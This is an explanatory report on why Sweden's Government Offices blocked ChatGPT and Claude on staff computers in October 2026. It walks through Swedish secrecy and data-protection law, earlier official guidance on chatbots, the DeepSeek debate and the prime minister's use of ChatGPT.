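# The Swedish Government Offices' Block on ChatGPT and Claude, October 2026

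## The Government Offices and the ways their staff can reach a chatbot

On Monday 26 October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices (Regeringskansliet), the authority made up of the prime minister's office and the ministries, blocked ChatGPT and Claude on staff work computers. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are chatbots. A user types or pastes in text, and a trained AI system, called the model, writes an answer. Mikael Wettercrantz, the digitalisation director of the Government Offices, told staff on the intranet that using AI services without an agreement could have "consequences for our information security", according to Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026), a short report from the news agency TT.

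After the block, ministry staff could still use Microsoft Copilot, an approved AI assistant, and some could still reach both ChatGPT and Claude through a separate platform. *Sverige strammer inn på KI* (Jørgenrud, 2026) described the aim as gathering the use of AI in tools that the employer has approved. Officials may therefore still give text to a model, but only through a route the employer has chosen. The reasons for this restriction depend on who the officials are and what material they work with.

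### Who works there, and on what

The Government Offices are the authority that prepares the government's business. Their officials investigate questions, draft bills, put together the budget and write the papers that ministers take into negotiations. In 2025 the organisation consisted of the Prime Minister's Office, ten ministries and an Office for Administrative Affairs, which provides shared support and services. The prime minister heads both the government and the Government Offices.

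Regeringskansliet had an average of 4,848 people in service during 2025, according to its yearbook for that year, the source of the latest official figure. The total includes the staff of government committees and diplomats posted abroad, but excludes anyone on full-time leave. Just under 3,000 are case officers without managerial duties, who do most of the drafting, and 215 are political appointees, including ministers. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs is by far the largest ministry, with 1,333 people, 506 of them stationed at missions abroad.

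In 2025, the year before the block, the Government Offices ran pilot projects with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). It also trained more than 500 employees, roughly one in ten, in the technology and how to use it in everyday work.

Much of what the staff write eventually becomes public, but it can be very sensitive before then. The Ministry of Finance works for months on a budget bill, and anyone who learns early of a tax change in the draft could profit from it. All the ministries prepare Swedish positions for EU negotiations, and a paper on how far Sweden will give way is useless once the other side has read it. EU work has also grown. Entries in the Government Offices' separate register for documents about Sweden's EU membership rose from 13,914 in 2021 to 36,164 in 2025.

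The Government Offices also handle material on defence and foreign affairs. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence worked on intelligence matters and threat assessments, while the Prime Minister's Office supported the government on national security and coordinated work on strategic deterrence. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs handled difficult consular cases, including that of a Swedish journalist imprisoned in Turkey. The government also still decides some appeals and requests for exemption itself. It decided 646 in 2025, most of them at the Ministry of Justice. These files can easily contain details of a named person's private life.

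Anyone can search the Government Offices' register and request public documents, and staff examine any document that may be secret before releasing it. An official who pastes a draft into a chatbot passes it to an outside company without that examination, probably without thinking of it as a release.

### Why the decision stops at the ministries

Most of the Swedish state is outside the ministries, in agencies (myndigheter) such as the Tax Agency. At the end of 2025, 212 agencies were under the government, not counting embassies and committees. They are organisationally separate from the ministries and largely decide for themselves how to do their work. Their managements answer to the government for the results.

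The government steers the agencies by issuing a standing instruction for each one, sending annual letters that set out funding and goals, handing out special assignments and appointing the agency heads. A formal government decision about chatbots could presumably reach every agency through one of those channels. A notice on the Government Offices' intranet is instead an employer's decision about its own computers, and it binds that employer's staff. A headline like Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) is therefore easy to misread, since a reader outside Sweden could well take "government" to mean the whole state.

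Statistics Sweden's *Number of employees by authority, governmental sector* lists 290,001 state employees for August 2026. The Government Offices account for less than two per cent of them. The two counts use somewhat different definitions, but the share would be similarly small under any definition. The Tax Agency, with 9,543 employees, is about twice the size of the Government Offices.

Ekot, the news desk of Sweden's public radio, surveyed several authorities for the story that first revealed the Government Offices' block. According to Dagens PS's report on the survey, the Tax Agency and the National Board of Institutional Care, which runs compulsory care for young people and for adults with addictions, had already put their own blocks in place. The Enforcement Authority, which collects debts, was still considering whether to do so.

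### One memo, three routes

In an invented but ordinary case, an official at the Ministry of Finance has a six-page confidential draft memo about an EU negotiation. The first pages set out Sweden's opening position, and page five describes the compromise the minister would accept if pressed. A superior wants a half-page summary by three o'clock. The official copies the whole text and looks for a chatbot to paste it into.

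Large models normally run on servers in a data centre. Wherever the memo is sent, the service must decrypt it, because a model cannot summarise encrypted text. Encryption between the official's computer and the server therefore protects the memo only from eavesdroppers along the way. Producing a summary does not change the model. The memo outlives the answer only if somebody stores it, for instance in a chat history or a log, and it can influence a later model only if the company then uses the stored text for training. Storage and training are separate decisions, and an agreement can permit one and forbid the other.

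In the first case, the official opens a public chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude in a browser, under the provider's ordinary terms and with no agreement between the provider and the employer. The provider receives the full memo, including page five. The service normally saves the conversation in the official's account, on servers whose location the provider chooses, quite possibly outside Sweden. Whether the text may be used for training depends on the provider's terms and often on an account setting. The official may have switched training off, but the employer cannot check this and has no contract to rely on if the setting was wrong.

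It is even harder to check afterwards what an official shared. The official can reread the chat, and the provider may keep logs. The Government Offices' own network records may show that a computer connected to the chatbot's website at 14.20, but not what the official pasted, unless they have equipment that decrypts and inspects web traffic. If the account is private and the official deletes the conversation, the employer may never establish whether page five was shared. PCWPlus.hu's *A svéd kormányzat blokkolta a ChatGPT-t és a Calude-ot biztonsági okokból* attributed the block to the worry that employees might share confidential information with AI models whose use no adequate contract or security rules cover.

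The official can instead use a contracted service, which the employer has bought under an agreement on how the supplier stores, uses and protects data. Copilot is the example at the Government Offices. The memo still leaves the computer, arrives in readable form at a large company's servers, and comes back as half a page. But the employer can use the agreement to name the countries where the supplier may store the text, set a date for deletion, rule out training, and limit which of the supplier's staff may look at it. Because the official logs in with a work account, the employer can close that account when the official leaves and, if the agreement and the settings allow it, check the logs to see who pasted what.

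Even so, the memo is not completely safe. The supplier can suffer a break-in or breach the agreement, and some documents may be too sensitive to share with any outside company, whatever it has signed. The employer has to judge these risks beforehand for each kind of information. The Government Offices made some judgement of this kind about Copilot, which they authorised after a risk assessment and with extra security measures, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

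The remaining possibility is a platform run for the employer, which passes each request to one of several models. The official logs in to a page that looks much like any chatbot and pastes in the memo. The platform's software forwards the text to whichever model the official or the employer has selected, then displays the answer. If the model runs on the employer's own servers, the memo need not go any further. If the model belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic and runs in that company's data centres, the memo goes there as well, and two organisations may hold a copy instead of one.

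So text sent through a platform can still reach the companies behind the models, but the employer gains some control over what they receive. The platform can store the chat history and the log where the employer controls them, forward the memo without the official's name, and refuse to send certain kinds of material to certain models. A separate agreement between the model company and whoever runs the platform determines whether the company may keep the text or train on it, and a weak clause in that agreement would undo much of the protection provided by the earlier precautions.

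Public bodies elsewhere have also built tools for their own staff. Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission introduced GPT@EC in 2024, on an experimental basis, to help its employees draft and summarise documents. The Government Offices' platform is called Intric, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), a repost that credits Swedish radio and television. But TT reported that the Government Offices had developed the platform themselves. This matters for the memo because whoever operates the platform is the first to receive page five.

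The same model could in principle write the same half-page summary through any of the three routes. An official comparing the results might see no difference, which partly explains why people use the service they already know from home.

### What a website block can and cannot stop

When an official types a chatbot's address, the computer looks up which server the address belongs to and then connects to it. An employer can interfere at either step, by blocking the name in its own look-up service or by sending all web traffic through a filter that checks each address against a list. It can also put the list into the settings of the browser or the computer itself. According to Il Post, staff at the Government Offices who try to open the blocked services are redirected to Copilot. This is a mild barrier and probably a sensible one, because officials on a deadline can still get a summary from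 a service covered by an agreement.

Whether the block applies outside the office depends on where the blocklist is installed. A filter in the office network has no effect on a laptop at home unless the laptop sends its traffic through the employer's network. A setting on the laptop itself applies anywhere. TT reported that staff would no longer be able to reach the services from their work computers, which suggests, but does not prove, that the block also applies at home. Euronews referred more narrowly to the browser-based versions. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer programs that run outside the browser, and a block on web addresses stops those only if it covers the servers they connect to.

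A blocklist stops only the services named on it. The Government Offices had earlier blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, according to InternetUA, but ChatGPT and Claude remained open until they were added too. Many other AI services exist, and some offer the same models under a different name and address. Translation sites, search engines and browser add-ons can also have AI functions, and an official may not notice that the text is going to a model. An employer can instead permit only approved sites, but officials research subjects from peat extraction to pension funds and need most of the open web, so a strict version would be hard to work under.

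A block on addresses also does not distinguish confidential text from harmless text, and it does not stop an official from pasting into Copilot a document that should not go there either. It does not delete text that staff gave to ChatGPT or Claude before 26 October, which the providers keep for as long as their terms and the users' own settings allow.

An official can also use a chatbot on a private phone over a mobile network or on a computer at home, without going through the employer's systems. Transferring the memo takes little effort. The official can photograph the screen, since current chatbots read text in pictures, or send the file to a private e-mail address if the employer's mail system allows it. Most people would probably not do this with a document marked confidential, but some might with one that feels routine. The employer would then know less than before the block, because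 it could no longer see even the visit to ChatGPT in its network records.

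## 2018 to 2023: Swedish law on outside IT services and the first advice on chatbots

The Government Offices told staff that the problem was the use of AI services without an agreement. This matters under Swedish law because an official who gives secret information to an outside company may be committing a crime, and the main exception for IT suppliers applies only when the company is working on the authority's behalf. Parliament added that exception in 2023, after years of argument about American cloud services, which provide storage and software over the internet from the supplier's own servers.

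### Public documents and secret information

Anyone may ask to read the official documents of a Swedish public authority, including the Government Offices. This principle of public access is set out in the Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the constitution. A document becomes official when it arrives at the authority or when the authority completes it, so a memo the authority is still writing is not yet official.

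The exceptions are in the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act of 2009. In its bill for the act, the Swedish government put the rules on releasing documents before the rules on secrecy to stress that openness is the norm.

The Act also bars officials from revealing secret information in any form, including in conversation, according to Regeringen's *Tystnadsplikt vid utkontraktering av teknisk bearbetning eller lagring av uppgifter* (2020), a bill about IT suppliers. The ban covers drafts and working papers that the public has no right to see yet, and an official who breaks it can be prosecuted.

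Whether information is secret usually depends on the harm its release would do. The authority starts by assuming that it can release some kinds of information and that it cannot release others. A few kinds are secret regardless of harm. In the invented EU memo, the compromise on page five would almost certainly be secret.

### Does a supplier's access count as disclosure?

The Act left open whether an authority discloses a secret file by storing it on a supplier's server if nobody at the supplier ever opens it. This question became urgent once authorities began to rent IT services.

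eSam, a cooperation body that had 41 member agencies in 2025, answered in 2015 that it had not, so long as it was unlikely that the supplier or another outsider would actually read the contents. Three years later eSam changed its view of suppliers under foreign law. In March 2018 the United States had brought in the CLOUD Act. American authorities can use it, normally with a warrant or a court order, to demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if the provider stores the data in Europe, as Försäkringskassan's *Molntjänster i samhällsbärande verksamhet* (2019), a white paper from the Social Insurance Agency, explains. In October 2018 eSam's legal experts concluded that an authority discloses secret information as soon as it makes it technically available to a supplier that such a law can compel to hand it over. The supplier did not need to have handed over anything.

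American companies disagreed with eSam's opinion. AmCham, the American Chamber of Commerce in Sweden, summarised it in a June 2019 memo and countered with the US Department of Justice's position that the CLOUD Act had only clarified older law and brought no new companies under American jurisdiction. The department may well be right, but this is a weak reply to eSam, because if the power is old, Swedish authorities had been running the risk for longer. *Why Cloud Services are Safe for Swedish Government Agencies*, a web page for customers from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, collected material supporting the American companies' side, including a brief titled *Don't Get Spooked by the CLOUD Act*.

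The Social Insurance Agency took a strict view. In its white paper of November 2019, it concluded that Swedish and EU law prevented authorities from putting secret information or personal data in some public cloud services if the supplier was subject to a law of this type, and noted that China, India and Russia had similar laws. The agency also thought the lawyers had mostly missed the larger question of whether the state should give private companies or other countries control over systems that society depends on. It decided not to let companies under such foreign laws run its own critical systems.

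The strict reading caused trouble for ordinary office IT. An authority cannot control what people send to it by e-mail, so it cannot promise that a rented e-mail system will never contain a secret. Regeringen's *Sekretessgenombrott vid utlämnande för teknisk bearbetning eller teknisk lagring av uppgifter* (2023), the bill that eventually changed the law, acknowledges that a few secret items could stop an authority from moving a whole system to a supplier, even if the move was otherwise lawful and sensible. Some authorities put off their decisions.

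### The laws of 2020 and 2023

Parliament first addressed the people who work for suppliers. An authority could already write a duty of confidentiality into a contract, but a supplier's employee who broke it committed no crime, whereas a civil servant who leaked the same file did. Since 1 January 2021, *Lag om tystnadsplikt vid utkontraktering av teknisk bearbetning eller lagring av uppgifter* (Svensk författningssamling, 2020) has imposed a statutory duty of confidentiality on anyone who takes part in a supplier's work for an authority. The duty extends to subcontractors but applies only where the authority has commissioned nothing more than technical processing or storage of information.

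That act is still in force. An amendment of 20 August 2026, in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2020:914) om tystnadsplikt vid utkontraktering* (2026), changed only the section that sets out which bodies count as authorities. But the act never gave an authority permission to hand over secret information.

In January 2021 a government inquiry proposed such a permission. It also took the firm position in the old dispute that an authority discloses information when it hands it to a supplier, even if encryption makes it unlikely that anyone will read it. The government largely agreed in its bill of March 2023, but made an exception for information whose encryption the supplier cannot break. The exception is of little use for chatbots, because a model needs readable text.

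Chapter 10, section 2 a, of the Secrecy Act has been in force since 1 July 2023. Under the wording in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i offentlighets- och sekretesslagen (2009:400)* (2023), an authority may give secret information to a company or another authority on three conditions:

- the recipient has a commission to handle the information on the authority's behalf;
- the commission is only to process or store the information technically;
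- the disclosure is not inappropriate in the circumstances.

The inquiry had wanted authorities to weigh the interest in secrecy against the interest in disclosure. The Security Service and the Tax Agency, among others, warned that the results could be arbitrary, and the government replaced this test with the broader question of whether disclosure is inappropriate. The government considered exempting the most sensitive kinds of information, but found it too difficult to list them. The police and the Prosecution Authority opposed the proposal outright. The prosecutors thought authorities should improve their information security first.

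Microsoft, Amazon's cloud company and the Swedish data protection authority also asked for a clearer definition of "technical processing", and Advokatsamfundet, the Swedish Bar Association, criticised the phrase at length. The Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency thought it too narrow for what authorities needed. The government kept it, arguing that Swedish law already used the phrase elsewhere and that it was neutral between technologies. This decision matters more now than in 2023, because a model that writes a summary may be doing more than technical processing.

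### The memo and the test

Suppose the official pastes the memo into ChatGPT under the ordinary terms. OpenAI then has page five in readable form, so the official has disclosed a secret. Section 2 a could make this lawful only if the Government Offices had commissioned OpenAI to handle the memo, and they have not. OpenAI is providing a service to whoever opened the account. Without a commission, Section 2 a does not apply, however well OpenAI guards its servers and whatever training settings the official has chosen. OpenAI's staff would also have no statutory duty of confidentiality, since that depends on a commission too.

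An official who uses a contracted service meets the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. The government's bill gave updates, backups, encryption, testing and support as examples of technical processing. The government did not want the section to apply to every outsourced service with a digital element, but it expected the range of tasks to change with technology. An automatic summary that only the authority receives probably qualifies. If the supplier also trained its own models on the memo, it would be using the text for its own purposes, and the section would hardly apply.

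Then comes the question of whether the disclosure is inappropriate. Several of the circumstances that the government listed in the bill bear on the memo:

| Circumstance | The memo in a contracted service |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and amount | Only six pages, but page five could damage Sweden's position |
| Confidentiality | In favour, if the supplier's staff have a statutory duty |
| Terms of the contract | Against, if the supplier can change them or keep the text |
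| Location and subcontractors | Against, if the text leaves the EU or passes through many companies |
| Other customers' data on the same servers | Depends on how well the supplier separates it |
| The security situation, in Sweden and abroad | Calls for more caution than in calmer years |

The Government Offices could reasonably accept the service for the opening position in the memo, which the other governments will soon hear anyway, but refuse it for page five. Another authority might refuse to use it for any of the memo. The government left the judgement to the authority responsible for the information, which allows flexibility but means two authorities can reach different decisions about the same supplier.

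An official working to a deadline cannot make this assessment. The authority has to do most of it before signing the contract, and for whole categories of information, because nobody can examine every document that will later pass through the service. The government suggested that authorities write down their reasoning when the material is extensive or sensitive. A public chatbot requires no contract preparation, so there is no natural point at which anyone would make the assessment.

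### National security and personal data

Stricter rules apply to security-classified information, which is secret and concerns Sweden's security. Under the Protective Security Act, an authority that wants to give an outside company access to it may have to carry out a special assessment, decide whether the arrangement is suitable, and consult a supervisory authority. Everyone involved in the work has a duty of confidentiality under the same act. These requirements apply in addition to section 2 a, so a supplier that is acceptable for a draft budget may be unacceptable for a defence plan. Some organisations prefer a flat ban. Locum (2021), which manages hospital buildings for the Stockholm region, did not allow its highest class of information in cloud services.

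The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, whether or not it is secret, and a name alone counts as personal data. An authority that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. The two must have a contract in which the controller gives the processor written instructions. The authority also needs a legal basis for using the data. An official who pasted a consular case into a public chatbot would probably break these rules even if nothing in the case was secret.

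If the data goes to the United States, the authority also needs a lawful basis for the transfer, usually the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. In 2023 the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision, a formal finding that personal data is sufficiently protected when sent to American organisations that have joined the framework. Authorities may send data to those organisations without extra safeguards.

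In 2025, the EU General Court rejected a challenge to the decision in the Latombe case, and the judgment was open to appeal. Shortly afterwards, eSam's memo *Uppdatering kring adekvansbeslutet i en turbulent tid* (2025) still advised agencies to plan for the decision's collapse. The framework relies on an American executive order that a president can revoke alone. It also relies on an oversight board. The new US administration removed three of the board's four members in January 2025, and an American court later ruled against the removals. The Swedish government still treated the decision as valid on 28 May 2026, in the Ministry of Finance's cloud policy, *En molnpolicy för Sverige* (Finansdepartementet, 2026).

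The framework makes a transfer of personal data lawful, but secret information remains secret and the CLOUD Act still applies. In the cloud policy, the government told public bodies to take such foreign laws into account when they buy services, but did not tell them to avoid American suppliers. It wrote that they can continue to use leading products from outside the EU if the products meet the needs of the work, including security and control over the data.

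### eSam's advice of May 2023

On 17 May 2023, six weeks before section 2 a took effect, eSam published the first common guidance for Swedish agencies on AI chatbots. ChatGPT was then less than six months old. eSam assembled the four-page *Råd vid intern kommunikation om användning av AI-baserade chattbotar* (2023) from messages that several agencies had already sent to their own staff, as a model text for others to adapt. eSam encouraged thoughtful use of new technology.

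The first four points cover general use. Staff should use chatbots ethically and respectfully, and as a supplement to their own work. They can ask very open questions that nobody could connect to the agency. They should also consider whether what they type is suitable, because the chatbot learns from it and because harmless-looking words may together reveal the agency's plans, strategies or coming decisions.

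Three points deal with information:

- Do not share internal information, which eSam defined as anything unsuitable for the agency's public website.
- Typing something into a chatbot means disclosing it, so leave out personal data and anything secret. The agency has no basis in the GDPR for processing personal data in this way.
- Do not enter internal code, source code, passwords or other internal information.

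eSam told staff to check the facts and sources in a chatbot's answers critically, and reminded them that they are as responsible for text from a chatbot as for text they have written themselves. It also said that agencies should be open about whether, when and how they have used the tools.

The last three points are about risks. Staff should tell their manager about errors or misuse. They should be careful with links, documents, macros and code, including AI-generated code. Foreign companies often supply these tools as cloud services, so the tools are subject to the same laws as other cloud services.

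eSam was too sweeping when it wrote that this type of chatbot learns from what people enter, but its point about disclosure does not depend on training. The public-website rule is also easy to remember, though it excludes a lot of harmless internal text, and a good part of what an official would most like a chatbot to summarise. On this advice, nobody should have pasted the EU memo into ChatGPT in 2023 either.

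### How lawyers apply the rules to AI

National guidelines followed in January 2025, and in October that year lawyers at the county administrative boards, the state's 21 regional agencies, published a fuller legal analysis. In *Utredning om de rättsliga förutsättningarna för AI på länsstyrelserna*, Fridén, Ortner and colleagues (2025) start, like eSam, from the premise that staff who write to an external AI system disclose information and cannot know how it will spread, even if they have switched training off. They conclude that, as a rule, staff may not enter anything secret. They mention section 2 a only in a footnote, as an exception that can apply in some cases. If a board builds and runs its own system, there is no disclosure, and staff can use more secret material there.

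The lawyers write that an individual employee usually has no right to sign contracts for the agency, and may not be able to bind it by accepting the terms of a free service either. In their view, finding the purchasing rules bureaucratic does not justify using a private account to avoid them, because the information still belongs to the agency's work. If an employee unlawfully discloses a secret, the employee is criminally responsible, not the employer. Under the GDPR, however, the agency as controller is normally responsible for how its staff and suppliers handle personal data.

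Fridén and colleagues were less sure whether the public had a right to see the chats themselves. A prompt (the text a user gives the model) might count as an intermediate product that never becomes official, while the answer might be a finished document that anyone can request. No court had decided the matter, and in 2026 a government inquiry took up public access and AI. The lawyers advised the boards to assume that chats could produce official documents, so staff may need formal permission before deleting a chat.

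Overall, they still saw good legal conditions for AI at the boards, provided that someone assesses each new use. They attached a checklist for individual employees, with eleven questions to ask before writing a prompt and eight to ask about the answer. The first question is whether the tool has gone through an information security analysis. Another is whether the employee could show the prompt to anyone who requested it under the principle of public access.

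## 2025: national guidelines, DeepSeek and the prime minister's use of ChatGPT

The national guidelines of January 2025 began as an attempt to get public bodies to use more AI. The government commissioned them on 4 July 2024 from the Agency for Digital Government (Digg) and the data protection authority (IMY). In the same decision, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten att ta fram riktlinjer*, the government told Digg to run training to promote AI in the public sector. Digg and IMY presented the guidelines to Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, in Stockholm on 21 January 2025, according to IMY's *National guidelines for generative AI in public administration are launched* (2025).

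### What the guidelines allow, and who decides

*Guidelines for generative AI for government agencies*, a summary by the copyright holders' organisation Rättighetsalliansen, counts 18 guidelines in seven areas: management and responsibility, information security, copyright, data protection, ethics, labour law and procurement. The same guidelines are meant for state agencies, regions and municipalities.

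Digg and IMY had about six months to produce the guidelines. In Digg's accompanying report, *Riktlinjer för användning av generativ AI och kompetenshöjande insatser* (2025), they called the guidelines a first version and wrote that nobody could have made complete and lasting ones in that time. They assumed that public bodies still used little generative AI. The guidelines would therefore be most useful to organisations that had not started using it, and those that had might well find them insufficient.

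The guidelines broadly advised public bodies to use the technology where it gives faster or better results, and to pay close attention to the law and the risks, especially when the data is sensitive. Digg and IMY left the choice of tools to each organisation and repeatedly advised every public body to have its own AI policy. Their two directors-general wrote in the foreword that public bodies could not simply avoid the technology and had to take a position on which tools to use.

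Mats Snäll, who led the work at Digg, explained the guidelines to state employers at a webinar in February. He said the guidelines did not tell anyone what to do, "just how you can think". The Agency for Government Employers (Arbetsgivarverket, 2025), which hosted the webinar, said that anyone expecting clear dos and don'ts may have been disappointed.

IMY was more definite about public chatbots. Its *GDPR vid användning av generativ AI* (2025), which collects the data protection part of the guidelines, points out that an employer can rarely set requirements for how these services work, how secure they are or how they handle information. Staff may enter sensitive material, which may then end up in a later model's training data. The employer must therefore decide whether and how staff may use these services at work before they start, and should put the rules in writing.

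The advice then depends on the official's type of account. Some versions of these services have terms written for private individuals and lack the data processing agreement that the GDPR requires. If an official uses such an account for work and enters personal data, the employer may become legally responsible for processing that it never arranged, and may be breaking the GDPR. IMY advises employers to tell staff that they may not use these services at work without prior approval and a proper agreement.

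This is the closest the guidelines come to a ban, and the employer can still say yes. Suppliers often sell business versions that do come with an agreement, which can, for instance, forbid the supplier to use the data for its own purposes. But many suppliers offer only standard terms, with little or no room to negotiate. An organisation that cannot follow the GDPR on those terms should not use the service. If it does sign, it must also configure the service correctly, because many suppliers leave it to the customer to ensure that the use is lawful.

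IMY also gave separate advice on AI assistants built into office software, such as Microsoft Copilot. Many public bodies already had office programs with an assistant they could switch on. These assistants usually have access to the organisation's own files, whereas a public chatbot receives only what somebody types, pastes or uploads.

A ministry may have left a folder of personnel files open to all its staff by mistake, without anyone noticing because nobody browses there. An assistant that searches everything its user is allowed to open could then include a colleague's sick leave in its answer to an innocent question. IMY therefore wants organisations to map what information they hold, where they store it and who can open it before they switch the assistant on. The assistant should never have wider access than the person using it. The assistant may also record prompts and answers, and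 the organisation has to check whether that amounts to a new use of personal data.

A contract therefore solves only part of the problem. A contracted assistant with access to badly organised files could expose more information than a public chatbot would. IMY still thought public bodies could use generative AI and comply with the GDPR. Making work more efficient can justify processing personal data, but riskier uses need firmer legal support.

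IMY's remit was personal data. An official could remove every name from the invented EU memo and satisfy most of this advice, but page five would be just as secret under the Secrecy Act. The guidelines did shift responsibility towards the employer. eSam's 2023 advice mainly listed things staff should not type, while IMY asked the employer to choose the service and sign the agreement first. The Government Offices used the same reasoning in October 2026, when they explained the block by saying that staff were using services without an agreement. The guidelines did not require a technical block, and an agency that signed a contract with OpenAI instead would have followed them equally well.

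### DeepSeek and the question in parliament

Within a month of the guidelines' launch, a member of parliament wanted much firmer measures on DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese company of the same name in Hangzhou. The chatbot had become widely known outside China in January 2025. Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) soon advised Norwegian organisations not to allow it on equipment with access to their work systems. The Norwegian parliament then banned it on phones, tablets and computers that could access the parliament's systems.

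The Danish parliament also acted, but accounts differ on how firmly. Söder's *Kinesisk AI-tjänst inom svensk statsförvaltning* (2025), the parliamentary question that raised the matter in Sweden, states that the Danish parliament decided politicians and officials should not use DeepSeek on devices it had issued. The OECD's *Norwegian parliament bans Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025), an AI-generated summary in its register of AI incidents, describes the Danish step as advice to uninstall the app.

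On 17 February 2025, Björn Söder of the Sweden Democrats, who supported the government in parliament at the time, asked the defence minister, Pål Jonson, why DeepSeek had not been banned in the Swedish state, particularly in security-sensitive work, and whether he would press for a ban. The Swedish parliament's administration had said that it was following the issue but had no current plans for a block or a ban. Söder thought this open to criticism, given the warnings in neighbouring countries, and called for a precautionary approach. Markus Wiechel, from the same party, asked a similar question.

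Söder referred to risks that "evidently" existed without saying what they were. Some of the risk is common to all public chatbots, while the risk specific to Chinese ones concerns who else can obtain the text. The Social Insurance Agency noted in 2019 that China, like the United States, has laws that can compel companies to hand over data. But Sweden has close security ties with the United States, and the EU has an adequacy decision covering many American companies but none for China.

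The government passed both questions to the justice minister, Gunnar Strömmer, who answered on 26 February. Under the Swedish constitution, parliament cannot pass a law that applies only to one specific case. Strömmer wrote in Justitiedepartementet's *Svar på frågorna 2024/25:801 av Björn Söder (SD)* (2025) that it is therefore impossible to legislate against a particular app or service.

Strömmer then pointed to the new guidelines and to each agency's own responsibility. An agency must judge what it needs to do to work securely, which can include deciding which services and apps staff may use. Organisations whose work affects national security must also carry out a protective security analysis to identify risks and the protection they need. If such an organisation considers an app a security risk, it can decide on its own to restrict it.

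Strömmer's constitutional argument was sound but limited, because Söder had not asked for a law. The government can steer agencies in other ways, such as through their standing instructions and annual letters, and Strömmer did not explain why it could not use those. The practical argument, that a map agency and an intelligence service face different risks, was stronger. But few agencies probably needed DeepSeek's own chatbot, and leaving more than two hundred agencies to examine it separately was a lot of work for a question with a fairly obvious answer.

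Belgium later imposed a central ban. Its minister for government modernisation, Vanessa Matz, ordered all federal officials to stop using DeepSeek from 1 December 2025 and to have its apps removed from government devices, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek use halted across Belgian federal workplaces*. Matz called the ban preventive. The Belgian cybersecurity centre had warned about data protection and the handling of sensitive information.

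The Government Offices eventually blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, but it is unclear when or why. InternetUA's report of 27 October 2026 places the DeepSeek block before that of ChatGPT and Claude but gives no date or reason. The TT report that Dagens PS published four days earlier does not mention DeepSeek.

The block was most likely introduced after February 2025. When Strömmer answered a direct question about DeepSeek in the Swedish state, he did not mention a block at the ministries, which would have been the obvious example of an authority making its own decision. This is weak evidence, since ministers often prefer not to describe their own security measures. The reason for the block was probably similar to Norway's, but that is a guess based on the timing of the warnings abroad.

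Whatever the date, the Government Offices treated the Chinese service more strictly than the American ones for some time, although no agreement covered any of them. This makes sense if the concern was China, but if it was the lack of agreements, the Government Offices had dealt with only a small part of the problem.

### The prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he quite often used ChatGPT and LeChat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, and that his colleagues also used AI in their daily work. He mainly wanted a second opinion, asking questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

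The remark caused a backlash in Sweden. Min's Euronews article *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* described the main objections. Some critics said voters had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. Swedish technology experts worried that politicians would base decisions on wrong information, since a model may have learned from incomplete or biased text and can make things up. They also worried that sensitive state information could be used to train later versions of ChatGPT, whose servers are in the United States.

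Kristersson's press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that no security-sensitive information ended up in the chatbots and that the prime minister used them "more as a sounding board".

This is plausible for the questions that Kristersson quoted. Asking what other countries have done about school grades or nuclear power reveals no more than a web search would. But when a prime minister asks a question, the topic alone can be informative. If Kristersson had asked how other countries had structured a bank levy, a reader of the chat might have guessed what the Ministry of Finance was working on. eSam had warned in 2023 that harmless-looking words can together reveal an agency's plans. Samuelsson's assurance also depended entirely on the user's judgement. In the remarks Min quotes, Samuelsson did not say whether the office had an agreement with either company.

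An agreement would not have reduced bias. A model that is biased towards some policies, or was trained on far more text about American schools than Finnish ones, gives the same skewed second opinion through a contracted service as through a private account. Kristersson's use of two chatbots from different companies was only a weak check on this, because models are trained on much of the same text and can share the same mistakes. A user who already knows the subject is more likely to notice those mistakes, and a prime minister has several thousand officials who can check an answer.

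The complaint about the mandate is weaker, at least against what Kristersson described. Prime ministers regularly take advice from unelected people, including party staff, consultants and old friends, and remain answerable for what they decide. The objection would be stronger if Kristersson had let a chatbot settle questions he did not have time to think about, but nothing in his interview remarks suggests that he did. Chatbot advice can still be harder for others to examine, because the Government Offices normally register and keep a ministry memo that contributed to a decision, while a chat in a personal account may leave no trace in their files.

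The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had faced similar criticism earlier in 2025 after *New Scientist* revealed that he had asked ChatGPT why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish member of the British parliament, wrote openly about using AI for speeches, and stressed that he chose the subject and the evidence and checked the result. In Sweden, the Social Democrat Olle Thorell had used ChatGPT in 2024 to produce 180 written questions to ministers. Critics said that he was overloading the ministers' staff at the Government Offices, who have to answer within a set time.

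In the same week as the Swedish argument, OpenAI announced that the whole American federal workforce could have ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations, for the next year at a nominal price of one dollar. OpenAI cited a pilot in Pennsylvania in which public servants reportedly saved about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. Kristersson was using the same chatbot, but federal staff were to get it through an agreement between their government and the supplier, which ordinary use of a public chatbot in Sweden lacked.

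TechSverige, the trade association of Sweden's technology companies, supported Kristersson. In *Under construction*, which it published in September 2025, its policy expert Fredrik Sand called it gratifying that Sweden had a prime minister so committed to AI that people criticised him for describing how he used it. Sand added that many people were trying to find ways to use AI in their work, and that it was probably best to go ahead.

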